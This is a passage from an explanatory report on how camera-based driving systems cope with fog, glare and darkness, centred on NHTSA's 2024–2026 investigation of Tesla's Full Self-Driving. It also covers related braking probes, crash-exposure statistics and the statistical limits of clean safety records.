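Rain, fog, dirt and ice are harder to reproduce on a track. Under the 2026 rules, manufacturers can often use data from public roads to show that their systems cope with these conditions. Perez and colleagues expect the conditions to have a significant effect but didn't test them.

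### The US investigation of Full Self-Driving

The most detailed public record of cars failing in poor visibility comes from an investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD). FSD steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must supervise it and take over when necessary.

NHTSA opened an investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system on 17 October 2024, after four crashes in which a car with FSD engaged had driven into sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one crash, the car struck and killed a pedestrian. The investigation covered about 2.4 million vehicles, and NHTSA examined whether FSD could detect such conditions and respond properly.

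By 18 March 2026 NHTSA had identified nine crashes, still with one death, and it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, in which it examines a suspected defect in depth. In the crashes it had reviewed, FSD either didn't detect that common road conditions were impairing its cameras or gave no warning until just before impact. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

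If FSD never detected the vehicle, either the image didn't show it or the detector missed it. If FSD detected the vehicle and then lost it, the images may have got worse, or the tracking software, which links detections from one image to the next, may have stopped tracking it too soon. NHTSA doesn't report how many crashes were of each kind.

The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA seven months later, on 27 June 2024, and began to develop an update to its degradation detection the next day. By Tesla's own analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if it had been installed at the time. It would apparently not have changed the other six, and "affected" could mean only an earlier warning.

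The upgraded case covers about 3.2 million vehicles. NHTSA is also looking at six more recent incidents that may be related, and it suspects that the degradation detection fails both in its original form and after the update. NHTSA believes there may have been more than nine such crashes, because Tesla said gaps in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying them all uniformly.

### What NHTSA asked Tesla

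On 2 July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 sets of questions. *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) defines reduced visibility as conditions that the car "cannot clear", such as dust in the air or a light source that prevents it from recognising objects. A footnote adds that wipers and headlights may clear ordinary rain and darkness. A crash on a normal dark road, with working headlights and a usable image, therefore seems to fall outside the investigation. But style overfitting would be easiest to recognise in such a crash, because the image would still contain the information the detector needed.

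Several of the questions could provide data that no public benchmark has:

- How far away can FSD detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare?
- How much time passes between the first appearance of fog or glare, the system's recognition of it, the warning and the moment FSD disengages?
- How many examples of fog, glare and dust did Tesla use to train and test the software that detects poor visibility, and how many errors of each kind did that software make?
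- Why did a 2024 update change the "FSD Degraded" warning from red to yellow and remove its chime?

The answers on detection distance would be the most useful. With them, one could repeat the stopping-distance calculation for real fog and find the highest speed at which FSD can still stop for what it detects. The question about training data covers only the software that judges visibility, not the detector that finds cars and pedestrians, so even a full answer wouldn't show whether the detector was trained on enough fog.

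NHTSA also wants an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to the limits of a camera-only system. The title suggests that someone at Tesla saw a benefit in radar, but a title is poor evidence and the contents aren't public.

NHTSA also lists 15 public statements and asks Tesla whether each is accurate. In one, Tesla wrote on X that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, responded to a post about FSD struggling in fog, rain and direct sunlight by saying that it "can operate in all conditions". A driver who believes such statements has less reason to take over when fog appears, so a late warning does more harm.

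Tesla's 24 answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including the details of each crash. The case still appears to be open. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, an article about a crash on 13 October 2026, describes the investigation as continuing and mentions no outcome.

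### Taxis with no driver to warn

The FSD investigation is largely about whether a driver gets enough warning. On 3 September 2026 Tesla put a small number of Cybercabs into commercial service in Austin, Texas. They have no steering wheel or pedals, so nobody in the car can take over after a warning, and the car has to slow down or stop by itself. NHTSA opened an inquiry the same day (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026), but it concerns how Tesla certified the vehicles under US safety standards, not visibility.

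Musk has described a weakness at night. He said the greatest difficulty is detecting low-contrast animals in weak light, especially small dark ones on grey asphalt, according to *Elon Musk'tan otonom sürüş itirafı*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ. The newspaper adds that Tesla has been gradually adjusting the operating hours of its Austin taxis, but doesn't attribute this to poor night vision.

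A detector could miss a dark cat on dark asphalt because the image contains too little information, or because its training images included too few cats at night, which are probably rare there compared with cars. Photographing the same cat under a street lamp would help to distinguish the two causes. If the detector still missed it in a bright, sharp image, darkness couldn't be the only cause.

### Braking for nothing

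The opposite error is to brake when the road is clear. On the day NHTSA sent Tesla its questions about visibility, the agency also closed a 2022 investigation of about 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars for unexpected braking. According to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026), the agency had about 300 reports when it opened the case. It received 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. In early 2022, Tesla had released software updates to address the problem.

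NHTSA judged the danger to be low. The cars stayed in their lanes, and the gap to the vehicle behind didn't shrink enough to cause a collision. A late detection at 72 km/h is usually worse than a brief, needless slowdown, so it is reasonable that the agency closed this case and upgraded the other.

The two errors can still be linked. A manufacturer can reduce false braking by improving the detector, which may reduce both errors, or by requiring higher confidence before the car brakes. Suppose the detector gives a shadow under a bridge a confidence of 0.5 and a pedestrian in fog 0.6. Raising the threshold from 0.4 to 0.55 prevents only the false alarm, but raising it to 0.65 also stops the car from braking for the pedestrian. Complaints about false braking would fall equally in both cases, and the missed detection would go unnoticed until a car encountered a pedestrian in similar conditions.

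The fall in complaints is therefore not evidence that Tesla's detection got better or worse. NHTSA seems aware of the possible trade-off. In July it asked Tesla what it had changed since April 2023 to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether the changes affected the number of real hazards missed. Tesla got more time to answer this and seven other questions.

### Crash statistics and exposure

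Tefft (2016), in *Motor Vehicle Crashes, Injuries, and Deaths in Relation to Weather Conditions*, found that 21% of US crashes between 2010 and 2014, or about 1.2 million a year, happened in adverse weather or on roads in poor condition. The share was 37% in winter and 12% in summer. The seasonal figures for deaths add up to about 5,100 a year, or 16% of all road deaths, so crashes in these conditions are somewhat less deadly than others, perhaps because people drive more slowly.

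These figures cover all drivers and mostly concern people, not detectors. They also don't measure how dangerous bad weather is, because that depends on exposure, the number of miles that people drive in it. If 10% of all miles are in adverse conditions, the crash rate per mile there is

$$\frac{0.21/0.10}{0.79/0.90} \approx 2.4$$

times the rate in good conditions. If the share of miles is 20%, the ratio is only about 1.1. The same crash count can mean that bad weather more than doubles the risk or that it hardly matters.

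For automated driving, exposure is even less certain. Nine crashes would be alarming if FSD had driven 100,000 miles in fog, dust and glare, but much less so if it had driven 100 million. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its monthly mileage in each driving mode, which will help, but it hasn't asked for a breakdown by weather. Some drivers will switch FSD off when they see fog ahead, so the miles it drives in fog may be the easier ones. If they switch it off more than 15 seconds before a crash, the crash doesn't count.

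Total mileage figures can mislead for a similar reason. Citing a Reuters investigation, Senator Edward Markey wrote to NHTSA in June 2026 that Tesla appeared to have promoted FSD with misleading and incomplete safety statistics. The letter (Senator Markey's office, 2026) also criticises gaps in the agency's own data. Even if Tesla's statistics are accurate and complete, an average over all driving mostly reflects ordinary conditions. A system that is safer than human drivers in clear weather but more dangerous in fog could still have a good average.

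### How little a clean record proves in rare weather

An operator might reply that its cars have never had a serious crash in fog. How much this proves depends on how far they have driven in fog. Let *p* be the chance of a crash in any one mile and *n* the number of miles without one. If the miles are independent, the chance of such a clean record is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}$$

The upper 95% bound on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

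$$e^{-pn} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Suppose a fleet has driven 100 million miles without a serious crash, and one in a thousand of those miles was in dense fog. Its overall rate of serious crashes is probably below 0.03 per million miles. But it has driven only 100,000 miles in fog, so the upper bound for fog is 30 per million miles, a thousand times higher. The fleet could therefore be extremely safe or quite dangerous in fog.

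The fleet would need to drive 3 million miles in fog without a crash to show that its crash rate in fog is below one per million miles. If fog made up the same share of its driving, that would mean 3 billion miles in total. Sending cars to look for fog would be quicker, but 100 test cars averaging 30 miles per hour would each need 1,000 hours in it. One crash would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million miles in fog.

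The real requirement is probably higher still, because the miles aren't independent. A hundred cars crossing the same foggy valley on one morning meet much the same fog, lorries and low sun, so they provide less evidence than a hundred cars in different places. A software update may also change how the detector behaves in fog, and the earlier miles count only as far as someone can show that the new version is at least as good.

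The same reasoning applies to track tests. If a car avoids the dummy in all five runs at one setting, the exact upper bound on its failure rate there is 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or 45%. (The shortcut 3/*n* is too rough for so few runs.) If the Pathfinder's perfect result covers all 40 runs that the IIHS method implies, its upper bound over the whole test is about 7%. The runs within a setting are nearly identical, so even this bound may be too low. A perfect result makes a major weakness unlikely, but it can't rule out a failure rate of one in fifty encounters in the dark.

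A major advantage of track tests is that every run contains a pedestrian. On the road, a car may drive thousands of miles in fog without anyone stepping into its path, and those miles provide little evidence of whether it would have detected someone who did.

### What the crash reports leave out

Public records often omit the details needed to find the cause of a crash. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) describes a Tesla that crossed the median of a New Jersey highway and killed a man. Tesla's data confirmed that driver assistance was on, but the published version was redacted. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reports three further deaths from federal records with similar redactions. An engaged system did not necessarily cause the crash, and even if it did, its detector may not have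 failed.

The crash of 13 October left many possible explanations open. Shortly before midnight, a Tesla drove through a closed section of motorway in Fairfield, California, past cones, flares and flashing lights, and hit a parked police car, seriously injuring the two officers inside. According to Digital Trends, the driver told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD engaged, but they hadn't confirmed that it was on.

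If it was on, the flashing lights may have disturbed the detector, as they did in Feldman and colleagues' videos. The flares may have overexposed parts of the image. Or the detector may have found everything, but the planning software failed to treat cones across the lanes as a closed road. The driver-monitoring system should also have detected that the driver was asleep. Only the first explanation could involve style overfitting, and even there, glare could instead have hidden information from the detector.

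NHTSA's nine crashes raise the same difficulty. The published documents don't attribute any of them to style overfitting. NHTSA has asked Tesla for the original video of each crash, with and without the system's annotations. An investigator could use it to test for style overfitting by running a second detector, trained on plenty of fog and glare, on the same frames. If the second detector found the vehicle ahead two seconds before FSD did, the camera had recorded enough and the fault lay in FSD's software. If it found nothing either, and people looking at the frames couldn't see the vehicle, more varied training would probably not have prevented the crash, and the car would have needed another sensor or a lower speed.
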